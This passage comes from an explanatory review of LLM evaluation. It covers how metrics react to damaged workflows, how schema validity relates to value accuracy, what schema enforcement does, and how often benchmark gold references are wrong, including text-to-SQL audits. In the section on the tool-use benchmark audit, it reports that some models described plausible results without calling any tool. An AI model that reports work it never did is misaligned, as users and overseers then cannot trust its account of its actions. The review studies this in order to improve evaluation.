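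They applied these changes to 4,973 workflows with at least five steps from WorFBench, the graph benchmark described earlier. Each kind of change affected 10, 30 or 50 percent of the steps, which gave nine versions of each workflow and 44,757 in all. GPT-4o made most of them, and a program checked that it had changed the right number of steps. When asked to reword a fixed number of steps, GPT-4o initially failed this check 44.7 percent of the time, so the researchers repeated the request or used other models. They also checked 90 versions by hand and found a fault in one, a merged workflow that still printed a shipping label but no longer sent the parcel.

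Only the kinds of damage come from LLEXUS. Most of the workflows are everyday tasks, and 86 percent come from WikiHow articles and a simulated household. The median workflow has only six steps, and the number of affected steps is always rounded up, so the severity labels can understate the damage. A "10 percent" deletion removes one step from a six-step workflow, or 17 percent.

### How seven metrics responded

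Kanda and colleagues tested seven metrics, all of which compare the new workflow with the gold one. The table shows the average scores of five of them at 10, 30 and 50 percent:

| Score | Missing steps | Merged steps | Reworded steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Graph F1 | 0.90, 0.76, 0.61 | 0.86, 0.66, 0.45 | 0.97, 0.91, 0.85 |
| BLEU | 0.79, 0.52, 0.29 | 0.87, 0.71, 0.51 | 0.85, 0.66, 0.50 |
| BERTScore | 0.81, 0.68, 0.72 | 0.41, 0.36, 0.32 | 0.94, 0.86, 0.79 |
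| Step order | 0.81, 0.61, 0.44 | 0.74, 0.46, 0.17 | 1.00, 0.99, 0.99 |
| LLM judge | 0.64, 0.36, 0.32 | 0.65, 0.41, 0.37 | 0.98, 0.99, 0.99 |

Graph F1 falls steadily as steps are removed, much as its formula predicts. If a six-step workflow loses one, two or three steps and the rest still match, its F1 is 0.91, 0.80 or 0.67. For a five-step workflow, the corresponding scores are 0.89, 0.75 and 0.57. The measured averages lie between these two sets of scores. Chain F1, the other structural score, had almost the same averages.

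Graph F1 also falls when steps are reworded but none are missing. With half of the steps reworded, 59 percent of the workflows scored below 1, and the lowest score was 0.27. With only 10 percent of the steps reworded, about 20 percent of the workflows still scored below 1. The graph structure hadn't changed, but some of the new wordings fell below the similarity threshold for matching steps. The average score was 0.85 after rewording half of the steps and 0.90 after deleting one in ten, so ranking by graph F1 alone would, on average, favor the workflows with missing steps.

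BLEU counts the short runs of words that two texts share, so both rewording and deletion lower the score sharply. A score of about 0.5 could mean either that half the steps were reworded or that roughly a third were deleted.

BERTScore compares words by their embeddings and, as expected, handles rewording better. However, its score rises from 0.68 to 0.72 when more steps are missing, because the evaluator pairs steps by position until the shorter list ends. If step 2 is missing, every later comparison uses the wrong pair. When more steps are missing, there are fewer comparisons, and those that remain are near the beginning, where the two lists are more likely to line up. An evaluator that first paired the steps by meaning would avoid this.

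The LLM judge, GPT-4o, distinguishes harmless from harmful changes most clearly. It gives reworded workflows almost full marks and takes off about a third for the mildest deletions. But it scores a workflow that has lost 30 percent of its steps (0.36) almost the same as one that has lost half (0.32). This may not matter to an engineer who would reject both. The judge is given the gold workflow, so these results don't show how well it would do without one. They also come from a single judge, which had made most of the altered workflows.

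### Turning a score into an alarm

To catch missing steps, Kanda and colleagues suggest sending a new workflow to a person for review if its Graph F1 is below 0.75. Workflows with 30 percent of their steps deleted score 0.76 on average, so this check missed many of them (41.6 percent). It caught nearly all of the workflows with 50 percent deleted, but it also flagged 21.5 percent of those in which half of the steps had only been reworded.

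The paper's results suggest that the step-order score, a version of Kendall's rank correlation, is a better alarm. The paper recommends it for detecting merged steps, with a threshold of 0.65. At that threshold, it also caught 70.5 percent of the workflows with 30 percent deletions and raised a false alarm for only 1.7 percent of the half-reworded workflows.

The difference is large in practice. Suppose a new language model produces 1,000 workflows, of which 100 have lost 30 percent of their steps and the other 900 have new wording in half of theirs:

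| Alarm | Damaged workflows caught | False alarms | Share of alarms that are real |
|---|---|---|---|
| Graph F1 below 0.75 | 58 | 194 | 23% |
| Step order below 0.65 | 71 | 15 | 83% |

With Graph F1, engineers would review 252 workflows to find 58 damaged ones, and might soon stop taking the alarm seriously. With step order, they would review 86 and find 71. These figures depend on the invented mix of workflows, so a team would need to repeat the test on its own workflows. Kanda and colleagues recommend this, and suggest raising an alarm only when two scores fall. An LLM judge could examine the unclear cases for half a cent to one cent per call.

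### A severe edit is not a difficult task

WorkflowPerturb defines severity as the share of steps changed, not the harm the change would do. Deleting "back up the database" therefore counts the same as deleting "thank the customer", although only the first deletion could cause a company to lose its records. Kanda and colleagues didn't run the workflows, so they can't tell which low scores would have led to a failure. They also didn't test added steps, wrong tools or wrong dependencies. Only 22 of their workflows have 16 or more steps, which is too few to show how the scores behave on long workflows.

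The severity of an edit is also separate from the difficulty of the task. For example, deleting half of a five-step recipe is a severe edit to an easy task, while one wrong subtraction in a long financial report is a tiny edit to a hard one. Perturbation experiments measure how a score responds to planted errors, but the researcher chooses which errors to include and how many.

This affects p directly. Suppose a check misses 5 percent of tables with missing rows and 60 percent of tables with one wrong number. If four-fifths of a model's faulty tables have missing rows and the rest have one wrong number, then:

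p = 0.8 × 0.05 + 0.2 × 0.60 = 0.16

On documents where the values are harder to work out, the proportions might be reversed:

p = 0.2 × 0.05 + 0.8 × 0.60 = 0.49

The check is the same in both cases, and a perturbation experiment could measure its two miss rates accurately, but the proportions have to come from the mistakes models make on real tasks.

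## Benchmarks and production logs that measure both form and content

Several studies score the same outputs for both validity and agreement with a gold reference. Because the models made the errors themselves, these studies can show how often real errors break the structure rather than leave it intact.

### Valid records with wrong values

The broadest comparison is the Structured Output Benchmark of April 2026, in which Singh and colleagues tested 21 models on Wikipedia passages, document pages and recorded meetings. Every model received the pages and recordings as transcripts, so differences in image or speech recognition don't affect the results. The table gives the highest score any model reached in each column, so one row can combine scores from several models.

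| Source | Records | Valid | Value accuracy | Records fully right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wikipedia text | 5,000 | 99.97% | 83.0% | 52.6% |
| Document pages (images) | 209 | 99.5% | 67.2% | 13.0% |
| Meetings (audio) | 115 | 99.1% | 23.7% | 0.9% or less |

Even on the meetings, 17 of the 20 models tested returned valid JSON more than 80 percent of the time. The transcripts are about eight times as long as the Wikipedia passages, and their questions are broader. One covers the key technical decisions about data and the tasks people took on. Length can't fully explain the drop, because the document pages are shorter than the Wikipedia passages and still harder. The schemas also become more complex from text to meetings, but this probably accounts for little of the drop, since most outputs stay valid.

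Validity is also a poor guide to which model is better. In the published figures for text, the rank correlation between validity and value accuracy is only about 0.08 across the 21 models, and about −0.25 without the two models that come last on both. Schematron-8B ranks third for validity but nineteenth for value accuracy, while GLM-4.7, which has the best value accuracy, ranks sixteenth for validity.

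These figures also give real values for p, the share of wrong outputs that pass a check, which here is the validity check. GPT-5.4 got 48.6 percent of the text records fully right and returned 0.03 percent in an invalid form, so p is above 0.999. GPT-OSS-20B, the weakest model, got 37.6 percent right and returned 14.2 percent in an invalid form, so p is (85.8 − 37.6)/62.4, or 0.77, which means the check catches nearly a quarter of its wrong records.

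### How much of the gap is false rejection

Both calculations count a record as wrong if it differs from the gold answer at all, even if the difference is harmless. Besides "United States" for "American", the benchmark gives no credit for "First of December" where the gold answer has "December 1st", or for an ISBN without the prefix "ISBN:". It also compares lists by position, which is why four of candidate A's six values were marked wrong. Singh and colleagues defend this rule for receipts and timelines, but accept that it penalises lists whose order doesn't matter.

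Their example about two film directors may contain a harsher case. Its schema requires a free-text explanation in a field called `reasoning`. Gold answers had to fit their schemas, so this one presumably includes an explanation that no model is likely to reproduce word for word. A model that got both names, both nationalities and the conclusion right would then score 5/6, or 83 percent. Not every record can have such a field, since the best model matched more than half of the text records in full.

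A second score gives partial credit for shared words. It raises the leading models' scores from 0.830 to 0.884 on text, from 0.672 to 0.837 on document pages, and from 0.237 to 0.464 on meetings. The large rise on meetings suggests that many answers there resemble the gold answers without matching them. But shared words are weak evidence that a value is right. For a product's target market, a model returned "25 to 35" where the gold answer was "15 to 35 years". That wrong answer scores 0.57, more than the 0.40 given to "First of December", which is right. Accuracy on meetings is probably higher than 23.7 percent, but neither score shows how much higher.

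*ScrapeGraphAI-100k* gives a rough idea of how many mismatches are harmless in another setting. GPT-5-nano repeated extractions that other models had made from web pages, and 74.4 percent of the values in shared fields came out different under exact comparison. The differences break down as follows:

| Kind of difference | Share of differences |
|---|---|
| Harmless, such as "NA" instead of an empty value | 28% |
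| One model gave a value and the other gave none | 29% |
| The values partly overlap | 23% |
| The values state different facts | 19% |

A language model classified most of the sampled wording changes, and nobody checked its classifications. Neither set of answers is a gold reference, so the table shows disagreement between models, not errors. Still, it suggests that exact comparison can considerably overstate the number of errors, but that most of the errors it counts are real.

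### The ranking and the newer models

Singh and colleagues work for the company that makes Interfaze-Beta, one of the ranked models. The model came sixth overall, which does not clearly suggest favouritism, but the company also chose the metrics. The overall score is an average of seven measures, four of which concern form.

In a later version of Interfaze's *structured output benchmark* ranking, GPT-5.4 is first by a tenth of a point because its outputs are more often valid, even though Gemini 3.1 Pro has higher value accuracy (82.0 percent compared with 79.8 percent) and gets more records fully right (54.2 percent compared with 46.9 percent).

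The other newer models on that page have similar results. Value accuracy is 80.6 percent for GLM-5.1, 79.5 percent for GPT-5.5 and 78.7 percent for Claude Opus 4.7, and between 97 and 99 percent of their outputs are valid. Text tasks have 93 percent of the weight in the original ranking, so these averages are weak evidence of performance on meetings.

Models may still be improving at extraction even though scores plateau near 80 percent. Interfaze's *Introducing the Structured Output Benchmark (SOB)* explains that the company turned reasoning off, or as low as each provider allowed, and limited outputs to 2,048 tokens (word pieces). We would also expect a plateau if false rejections capped the score.

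### Structures that models can't complete

Validity is much more informative when the required structure is very large. Contextual AI's *ExtractBench* tested six models on 35 documents in February 2026, and counted a field as passed if it met the schema's rule for that field. It counted every field in an invalid output as failed.

| Documents | Fields in schema | List items per document | Valid outputs | Fields passed |
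|---|---|---|---|---|
| Credit agreements | 13 | 16 | 67% | 56.3% |
| Sports results | 12 | 20 | 90% | 12.5% |
| Résumés | 31 | 44 | 62% | 18.4% |
| Research papers | 16 | 310 | 39% | 20.8% |
| Financial reports | 369 | 182 | 0% | 0% |

On the research papers, which have long lists of citations, ranking the models by validity gives almost the same order as ranking them by agreement with the gold answers. Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash each returned five valid outputs out of six and passed 49.0 and 47.9 percent of fields, respectively. Claude Opus 4.5 returned two valid outputs and passed 16.7 percent, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro returned one each and passed 5 to 6 percent, and GPT-5 returned none. On the sports results, five of the six models returned valid outputs every time. Their pass rates were all between 13 and 18 percent, so a validator would have missed nearly all of their failures.

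Some of these numbers make the outputs look worse than they were. Of the 42 attempts at the financial reports, 20 failed because of a trailing comma, an extra comma before a closing bracket. A short program could remove it, but nobody scored the values in those outputs. Another 19 attempts returned nothing usable. Credit agreements have a validity of only 67 percent because the two Claude models couldn't accept documents longer than 100 pages. The other four models produced valid output for every agreement.

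The pass rate on sports results is low partly because the scoring of lists penalises differences in structure even when most of the values are right. The paper reports an accuracy of 72.9 percent across all valid outputs. But its models passed 844 fields, and the schemas of the valid outputs contain 1,874, which would give 45 percent, so the two percentages must be based on different ways of counting fields.

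The software used to call a model, rather than the model itself, may cause low validity. *Schema-Validated LLM Workflows* tested one model on the same five business tasks through six pieces of Python software, in 5,400 runs. With three of them, almost every output was valid and the average quality score was between 0.91 and 0.94. The other three did much worse, which lowered overall validity to 68.4 percent. A team that sees many invalid outputs therefore has reason to check the software before replacing the model.

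### What the production logs add

*ScrapeGraphAI-100k* contains 93,695 extractions from mid-2025, collected from users of a web-scraping library, so its schemas are ones people actually used rather than ones chosen for a benchmark. Of these extractions, 96.5 percent are valid. Validity falls from 98 percent to 20 percent when the schema is nested seven or more levels deep, and to about 65 percent when it has 200 or more keys.

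This threshold mostly describes one older model, since GPT-4o-mini handled 87 percent of the requests. Schemas this deep are also rare, with an average depth of 4.9 across the dataset, and at least half of the dataset uses one template for the contents of books. The correlation between depth and validity across the whole dataset is only −0.09. A firm with ordinary schemas could therefore use the system for months without seeing this failure.

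The November 2026 revision of the paper adds two newer models, tested on 2,761 shorter tasks from the same source. The field F1 in the table measures how closely the names and nesting of the fields match those in GPT-5-nano's answers.

| Schemas | Tasks | GPT-5.6: valid | GPT-5.6: field F1 | Claude Sonnet 4.6: valid | Claude Sonnet 4.6: field F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simplest group | 493 | 99.6% | 0.98 | 99.0% | 0.97 |
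| Seven or more levels | 408 | 98.0% | 0.84 | 96.8% | 0.82 |
| 200 or more keys | 72 | 90.3% | 0.73 | 93.1% | 0.78 |

Models now have little trouble producing valid output with seven levels of nesting. The tasks differ from those behind the 20 percent figure, but the improvement is too large for that to be the likely reason. Models now begin to differ in validity only on larger schemas than before, and that threshold will probably keep rising.

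Field F1 still falls by about 15 points on the deep schemas, likely in part because a record can leave out optional fields and remain valid. It may also be GPT-5-nano that left out or added fields, since its answers aren't gold.

The 100 hand-checked records were GPT-5-nano's answers to some of these tasks. Annotators edited 77 of them. Across all 100, they changed 31.7 percent of the values, and they also removed 44 values and added 23. The 31.7 percent includes correct paraphrases, which annotators had to replace with the wording on the page, so it is not quite an error rate.

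The researchers then used the corrected answers as gold references to score four models. The last row is for a small model they had trained to imitate GPT-5-nano.

| Model | Valid | Field F1 | Value score |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-nano | 100% | 0.963 | 0.640 |
| GPT-5.6 | 100% | 0.986 | 0.595 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 98% | 0.940 | 0.499 |
| Small trained model | 90% | 0.887 | 0.452 |

In the value score, numbers and yes-or-no values must match exactly, but text gets a BLEU score, which works badly on values as short as a name or a price. A correct answer worded differently from the reference can score low, and a wrong one that shares some words with it can gain credit. GPT-5.6's score of 59.5 therefore doesn't mean that it got 59.5 percent of the values right.

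The table also doesn't show that GPT-5-nano is better than GPT-5.6. The annotators started from GPT-5-nano's drafts, so any value they left alone became the gold answer word for word. The two scores' margins of error also overlap. The safer finding is that a validator gives both models full marks on a set where one of them needed corrections in three-quarters of its records.

### What happens when software enforces the schema

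If invalid outputs and wrong values had the same cause, forcing a model to follow the schema should reduce both. Singh and colleagues tested this with three models on the 115 meetings. The baseline run included the schema only in the prompt, while in the second run the provider also enforced it.

| Model | Valid before | Valid after | Value accuracy before | Value accuracy after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
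| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 86.0% | 95.6% | 23.7% | 27.0% |
| Gemini 3 Flash Preview | 77.3% | 86.9% | 19.0% | 21.2% |
| GPT-5.4 | 86.9% | 80.8% | 18.0% | 17.3% |

Value accuracy changed by between −0.7 and +3.3 points, and this small effect seems to come from the change in validity. The benchmark scores every value in an invalid output as zero, so value accuracy rises when more outputs are valid. Dividing value accuracy by validity gives a rough accuracy for the valid outputs alone, which changed by less than one point for all three models. Enforcement made more of the Gemini records valid but did not make their contents more accurate. GPT-5.4's lower validity is odd, since enforcement is supposed to guarantee the form.

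Tenckhoff, Koddenbrock and Rodner (2026), in *LLMStructBench*, ran a larger test with 22 open models. Each model turned 995 invented workplace emails, such as sick notes and requests for IT support, into JSON records. These are the totals for almost 22,000 outputs under each condition:

| Result | Schema in the prompt | Schema in the prompt and enforced |
|---|---|---|
| Outputs that failed completely | 1,597 | 18 |
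| Missing fields or values | 2,879 | 1,169 |
| Wrong values or extra fields | 14,171 | 20,652 |
| Records fully right | 7,791 | 7,646 |

Enforcement removed nearly all the outright failures, but the number of fully correct records fell slightly. If a wrong record "passes" whenever it isn't an outright failure, p rises from 0.89 to 0.999. Many errors that a parser would have caught became wrong values that it can't catch. A third condition enforced the schema but left it out of the prompt, and only 6,129 records were fully correct. Including the schema in the prompt apparently helps models put the right content in each field, so a team should keep it there even when software enforces it.

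The effect of enforcement depends on the model. Phi3, a small model that often failed to return readable JSON, did best with enforcement. For GPT-4o, which Tenckhoff and colleagues tested separately, enforcement increased the number of records with errors from 473 to 555.

Even the best models got only about half of the records fully right, which is surprising because the emails are short and their schemas simple. Strict comparison may again be part of the reason. The support tickets include a free-text description of the problem, and a model that describes a locked folder in its own words can have the whole record marked wrong. The same models had an F1 of 0.96 when near matches earned partial credit.

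Enforcing a schema can also make answers worse. In *The Constraint Tax* (2026), which tested small models, prompting for JSON gave 70.0 percent valid outputs and 31.5 percent right answers. A strict schema with room only for the answer raised validity to 99.0 percent but lowered right answers to 26.8 percent. The share of answers that were both right and usable still rose slightly, from 24.5 to 26.8 percent, because some of the right answers from prompting were in invalid outputs, which software can't use. But valid outputs with wrong answers rose from 45.5 to 72.2 percent, which outweighs the small gain if nobody checks them.

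The loss was avoidable. The share of answers that were both right and usable was 36.5 percent when the schema also had a field for the model's reasoning, and 40.7 percent when the constraint applied only later in the response. A strict schema may therefore do harm mainly by making the model answer before it has reasoned through the problem.

Enforcement may be unavailable for large schemas. When Contextual AI repeated its test with each provider's enforcement switched on, validity fell from 51 to 37 percent, largely because providers refused some schemas. All of them refused the résumé schema, for which 62 percent of outputs had been valid without enforcement. Where providers accepted the schema, the results were mixed. The share of fields GPT-5.2 passed on research papers rose from 6.2 to 51.0 percent, while GPT-5's share on credit agreements fell from 86.9 to 70.0 percent.

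Refusals also explain part of the results for Claude Sonnet 4.6 in *ScrapeGraphAI-100k*. Excluding calls that only hit a rate limit, the provider rejected 4.5 percent of the schemas in the simplest group and 91 percent in the most complex. When it accepted a schema, 99.9 percent of outputs were valid. The researchers reran the rejected tasks without strict enforcement, which is why the model's overall validity still looks high. A team that counted only accepted calls would report near-perfect validity and miss the rejected schemas.

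### Workflows and process diagrams

*ComfyUI-R1* (Xu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) also measures form and content separately, but for graphs. It asked models to build image-processing workflows from written descriptions. A workflow was valid if all its nodes existed and its connections formed no loops. The paper then compared the workflow with a gold one, using the chain and graph scores from WorFBench. The first three models in the table are general-purpose models that were given worked examples with reasoning, and the last was trained for the task.

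| Model | Valid | Chain F1 | Graph F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Coder-7B | 41% | 0.22 | 0.10 |
| GPT-4o | 92% | 0.50 | 0.29 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 97% | 0.57 | 0.38 |
| ComfyUI-R1 | 97% | 0.62 | 0.51 |

Validity can identify the weakest model, which often fails to produce a working graph, but it can't distinguish the top two, whose Graph F1 scores differ by 13 points. That difference may overstate ComfyUI-R1's advantage, because its training rewarded it for choosing the same nodes as a gold workflow, and a workflow with different nodes could produce an equally good picture.

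Training on the gold style has an even larger effect in *INSTRUBPM* (Çelikmasat, Özgövde and Aydemir, 2025). *INSTRUBPM* tested how well models turn descriptions of business processes, such as loan applications, into diagram code, using 180 descriptions. None of Gemini 2.5 Pro's outputs parsed at first, because the model wrapped the code in formatting marks. After a small program removed the marks, 96.1 percent parsed.

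They then compared the shape of each diagram with the gold one, ignoring all labels. The five commercial models scored between 30 and 44 out of 100, and a small model trained on the same collection scored 99.44. The commercial scores are strangely low, since two diagrams of average size would score about 48 even if none of their arrows matched. Either the commercial models drew much larger or smaller diagrams, or something else in the comparison lowered their scores.

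The trained model's score is also suspicious. It equals 179/180, and exactly 179 of its diagrams could be parsed and converted, so all 179 seem to have matched the gold shape exactly. The collection's 30,000 descriptions cover only 15 kinds of process, so the model may have learned shapes that recur in the test.

Çelikmasat and colleagues also ran reference-free checks based on guidelines for readable diagrams. The trained model passed seven of the eight selected rules at least 96 percent of the time. The eighth rule is to avoid "inclusive or" branches, where a process can follow one path or several at once. Only 81 of the model's 179 diagrams passed, because the gold diagrams often use such branches and the model had learned to do the same. A model can't follow this rule and also match the gold diagrams that use these branches.

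## What audits of gold references have found

A wrong gold reference makes the evaluator reject correct outputs and accept outputs that repeat the annotator's mistake. Auditors have looked for such mistakes most thoroughly in text-to-SQL benchmarks, where a model turns a question into a database query, and have found many.

### Two SQL benchmarks under review

In January 2026, Tengjun Jin and three colleagues at the University of Illinois published *Pervasive Annotation Errors Break Text-to-SQL Benchmarks and Leaderboards*. They audited BIRD Mini-Dev, which has 498 distinct questions from BIRD's development set, and the 121 tasks in Spider 2.0-Snow with public gold queries. The audit had three stages:

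1. SAR-Agent, a program built on OpenAI's o3 model, examined every example. It read the question, any hint supplied with it, the schema and the gold query, ran test queries of its own on the database, and wrote a report.
2. Two of the authors independently checked every example that SAR-Agent had flagged, and all four discussed the cases on which the two disagreed.
3. They searched the same databases for repeats of the mistakes they had found. For Mini-Dev, they also included 161 faulty examples from an earlier list by the company Arcwise.

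The audit found faults in 263 of the Mini-Dev examples (52.8 percent) and 76 of the Spider 2.0-Snow examples (62.8 percent). Some faults probably went undetected, because SAR-Agent had missed 23 of Arcwise's 161 cases and nobody systematically reread the examples it passed. The table shows how many examples had each kind of fault, and some examples had more than one.

| Fault | BIRD Mini-Dev | Spider 2.0-Snow |
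|---|---|---|
| The gold query's logic doesn't match the question | 77 | 37 |
| The gold query misreads the data or schema | 152 | 44 |
| The query or hint relies on wrong domain knowledge | 28 | 9 |
| The question is ambiguous | 78 | 18 |

One Spider 2.0-Snow question asks for the daily weather in July 2019 within 5 km of latitude 26.75 and longitude 51.5, a point in the Persian Gulf. The gold query contains `ST_POINT(26.75, 51.5)`, but the function takes longitude first, so the query looks up the weather in north-western Ukraine. A model that correctly wrote `ST_POINT(51.5, 26.75)` would fail the test.

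The most common fault, misreading the data, is harder to spot because the query looks reasonable. In a database about a student club, one event can have several budget rows, and some gold queries don't add them up. Hints can be wrong too. One says that "grades 1 through 12" means K-12, which also includes kindergarten. The gold query follows the hint, so a model that answers the question as written is marked wrong.

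### What happened to the rankings

Jin and colleagues drew 100 random examples from the full BIRD development set and corrected 48 of them. They changed 41 gold queries, 19 questions and 17 hints. For six examples they also changed the database, because a wrong query had returned the right result by accident. They ran 16 open-source systems on the original and corrected versions.

Accuracy rose for 12 systems and fell for four. CHESS went from 62 to 81 percent, which moved it from 7th place to a tie for 1st. MAC-SQL rose from 14th to 5th, while OpenSearch-SQL fell from 2nd to 11th. The average system moved five places.

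Much of CHESS's gain came from outputs that were already correct. In 12 examples, only the gold query changed and CHESS's result went from wrong to right. In 11 of them, its original query already matched the corrected gold. In contrast, SFT CodeS-15B fell from 56 to 52 percent. In two examples, it had received credit for making the same counting mistake as the annotators.

The ranking of the 16 systems on the 100 original examples correlated 0.85 with their ranking on the full development set, so the sample was fairly typical. But it correlated only 0.32 with their ranking on the corrected versions of the same examples. With so few systems, the 0.32 is imprecise, with a rough 95 percent interval of −0.2 to 0.7. The systems also received the rewritten questions, so some of the change in ranking came from clearer instructions rather than more accurate scoring. The audit gives good reason to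 distrust the old ranking, but 100 examples are too few to establish a new one.

Zhou, Colaco and colleagues (2026), in *SALUS*, a later audit of BIRD, estimate how large a lead has to be before it means anything. If a benchmark has N questions, correcting one gold query can change the gap between two systems by at most 2/N. If e gold queries are wrong and the corrections help or hurt at random, the standard deviation of the gap is at most:

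σ = 2√e / N

With 564 wrong gold queries out of 1,534, σ is 3.1 percentage points, and any lead below 5.1 points could be due to those errors. By this standard, the top system on the development set isn't reliably better than any of the next 20. This is a worst case because similar systems tend to gain or lose on the same corrections.

### Wrong queries and unclear questions

An auditor can replace a wrong gold query, but an ambiguous question has no single correct query. One BIRD question asks for the "doctor's diagnosis", and two tables in the database have a diagnosis column. Whichever column the gold query uses, a model that reasonably chooses the other can be marked wrong. The benchmark's makers have to reword the question, accept several answers or drop the task. In seven Spider 2.0-Snow tasks, the gold query removes quotation marks from the result, although the question doesn't mention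 this step and a model has no other way to infer it.

Some tasks have both an ambiguous question and an incorrect gold query. In one, the question is which driver in the French Grand Prix was slowest on the third lap, but it doesn't specify the year or whether to return the driver's name or number. The gold query also sorts the lap times as text, which puts "11:00" before "2:00". Jin and colleagues reworded the question, converted the times to numbers and added an 11-minute lap to the database so that sorting by text would give a wrong answer.

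The overall error rates include all of these faults. In Mini-Dev, 185 of the 263 faulty examples have no ambiguity, which is 37 percent of the full set. In Spider 2.0-Snow, 58 of the 121 examples in the full set, or 48 percent, are faulty but have no ambiguity. Some of these examples still don't have a wrong gold query in the narrow sense, because the query correctly follows a bad hint.

*Human-Level Text-to-SQL via Reinforcement Learning on Verified Data, Without Pipeline Engineering* (Zhu, Choi and colleagues, 2026) describes two corrected versions of Mini-Dev. The full version changes 132 gold queries, 88 questions and 97 hints. The other changes only 80 gold queries, or 16 percent of the set, and leaves the questions and hints as they are, flaws included. The share of gold queries that are wrong for the task as written is therefore closer to 16 percent than to 53 percent, while the higher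 figure is a better estimate of how often the whole task is unsound.

### Why the counts differ so much

Other audits of BIRD's development set report very different totals. *NL2SQL-BUGs* (2025) used GPT-4o to look for errors and people to confirm them. In *MCI-SQL*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2026) had ten graduate students correct the whole set over 15 days. Zhou and colleagues had two doctoral students read 200 random tasks and two professors settle the students' disagreements.

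| Audit | Tasks examined | Share with faults |
|---|---|---|
| *NL2SQL-BUGs* | 1,534 | 6.9% |
| Wang and colleagues | 1,534 | 26.9% |
| Zhou and colleagues | 200 | 34% |
| Jin and colleagues | 100 | 48% |

The lowest figure is a minimum, since it excludes anything GPT-4o missed. Wang and colleagues kept a gold query if its result was right, even when its logic was poor. Jin and colleagues count a question as faulty if it doesn't make the output format clear. The results from the two random samples differ by more than chance would usually produce, so the auditors' standards probably differ too. Even when applying the same standard, the two doctoral students agreed on whether the gold query was right for 86 percent of the tasks they labelled.

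Zhou and colleagues also classified 166 confirmed errors, of which 134 were wrong queries and only 14 were ambiguous questions. This ratio is not a reliable measure of how common ambiguity is, because most of the errors came from a search for tasks in which BIRD's makers had later changed the query but not the question. Such a search would rarely find ambiguous questions.

BIRD's makers released a revised development set in November 2025 after a review by doctoral students and engineers. Of the 68 errors in the random sample of 200, 47 remained, and the estimated error rate for the whole set fell only from 39 to 37 percent.

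Some audits come from teams whose own systems are being compared. On the 412 tasks that Wang and colleagues corrected, their system's accuracy rose from 44.7 to 65.8 percent, while a rival's rose from 42.0 to 43.9 percent. Across the whole set, their system's lead grew from 3.3 to 8.5 points. Favouritism is not the only possible explanation, since the rival learned from BIRD's training set and may have picked up the annotators' habits. Still, an independent team should repeat the correction before anyone relies on the larger lead.

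*GBV-SQL* (2025) reports 96.5 percent accuracy on the older Spider benchmark after excluding tasks with errors in their gold references. Its audit found 183 such errors among the tasks its system had failed and 62 among those it had passed. The excluded tasks were mostly failures, so the score would have risen sharply even if some of their gold references were correct.

Training a model on corrected examples is another way to test whether the corrections are real. Zhu and colleagues had experts check about 2,500 BIRD training examples, each in two to four rounds, and 61 percent needed changes. A model trained on the corrected examples was 11 to 16 percent more accurate on the two corrected versions of Mini-Dev than one trained on BIRD's original data. Part of this gain may come from shared conventions, because the same group corrected both the training and the test examples. But the model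 also did better on Spider 2.0, which different people made.

### When the gold contradicts the instruction

When a program generates a benchmark, a bug can produce hundreds of wrong gold references. *Measuring What Tool-Using LLM Agents Actually Do* (Gurram, 2026) studied a benchmark in which models answer requests by calling simulated tools for calendars, weather, medical records and shopping. Each task's gold reference records the calls that a model should make. In 360 of 945 tasks (38 percent), these calls contradicted the request the model received.

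The program that made the tasks filled in a request with random values, then often drew new random values for the gold calls. For example, a request might be for a three-day forecast while the gold call specified five days. The most common conflicts were in product numbers (96 tasks), the number of forecast days (91), the set of tools (58) and appointment dates (57). Other gold calls did not account for conditions such as "if it is in stock".

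Gurram therefore rebuilt the gold references from the requests. The requests follow 38 templates, so a short parser for each template can recover the city, date or product. Because the tools are deterministic, the evaluator can also compute anything the request leaves to be looked up, such as the cheaper of two products. The results are still gold references, but they are justified by the requests.

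The models completed 46.8 percent of the tasks correctly under the rebuilt gold, compared with 27.5 percent under the stored gold. The ranking of the seven models barely changed, with one pair swapping places (a Kendall correlation of 0.90). Errors made by a random number generator lower every model's score about equally. The human errors in BIRD affect systems unequally, because only some systems reproduce the annotators' habits. A wrong gold set can therefore produce badly wrong scores but a nearly correct ranking, or it can distort both.

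Human labels also contained errors. Three annotators judged 100 of the models' runs using stored reference texts such as "Event deleted", which describe a task without answering it. The annotators agreed closely with each other but disagreed with the rebuilt check on 18 of the 85 runs it could score. When Gurram compared these 18 with the tools' real outputs, the check was right in 16 and the other two were unclear. In eight of the 18, the model had described a plausible result without calling any tool.

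The instruction was more reliable than the gold reference here because the requests were precise enough to determine an answer. Gurram had to exclude 146 other tasks whose requests were not, including 25 with relative dates such as "tomorrow" and 94 general knowledge questions.

Vaghasiya, Bhat and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking the Benchmarks*, found a similar fault in τ²-Bench, a benchmark of customer service tasks. In one task, a user cancels two reservations and asks what the other upcoming flights cost. The remaining two cost $402 and $306, so the model answers $708. The evaluator checks for "1628", a total that includes the cancelled reservations, and fails the answer even though the model has taken every expected action.

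Anyone can check that sum, but the audit's overall figure of 92 wrong verdicts in 496 across four benchmarks is better treated as provisional until others check it, because several of its authors work for a company and the paper promotes a replacement benchmark. The 92 include verdicts caused by faulty scoring rules as well as faulty gold references. The audit also doesn't suggest that LLM judges avoid the problem, since the highest rate of wrong verdicts, 30.5 percent, was on a benchmark that uses one.

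### Gold graphs made by software

Some benchmarks have no human-written gold. *SciFlow-Bench* (Zhang, Lin and colleagues, 2026) tests whether models can draw the diagrams that explain a method in a scientific paper. A group of AI agents converts each original figure into a graph of boxes and arrows, which serves as the gold. The same agents then convert the model's drawing into a graph, and the evaluator compares the two graphs.

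To check the gold, trained annotators corrected the graphs for 100 of the 500 figures. The automatic graphs had an F1 of 0.91 for boxes but 0.71 for arrows. For arrows, F1 ranged from 0.62 in machine learning theory to 0.81 in language processing. Precision for arrows was 0.69, so the annotators rejected about three in ten of the automatic arrows. Recall was 0.77, so nearly a quarter of the arrows the annotators wanted were missing.

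Even these figures may be generous. The annotators edited the automatic graph instead of drawing their own, and people who edit a draft tend to leave doubtful parts alone. This may also have happened with the corrected web extractions in *ScrapeGraphAI-100k*. In addition, the same agents read both the original and the model's drawing, so if they misread a certain kind of arrow in both, the mistakes match and the model gets credit.

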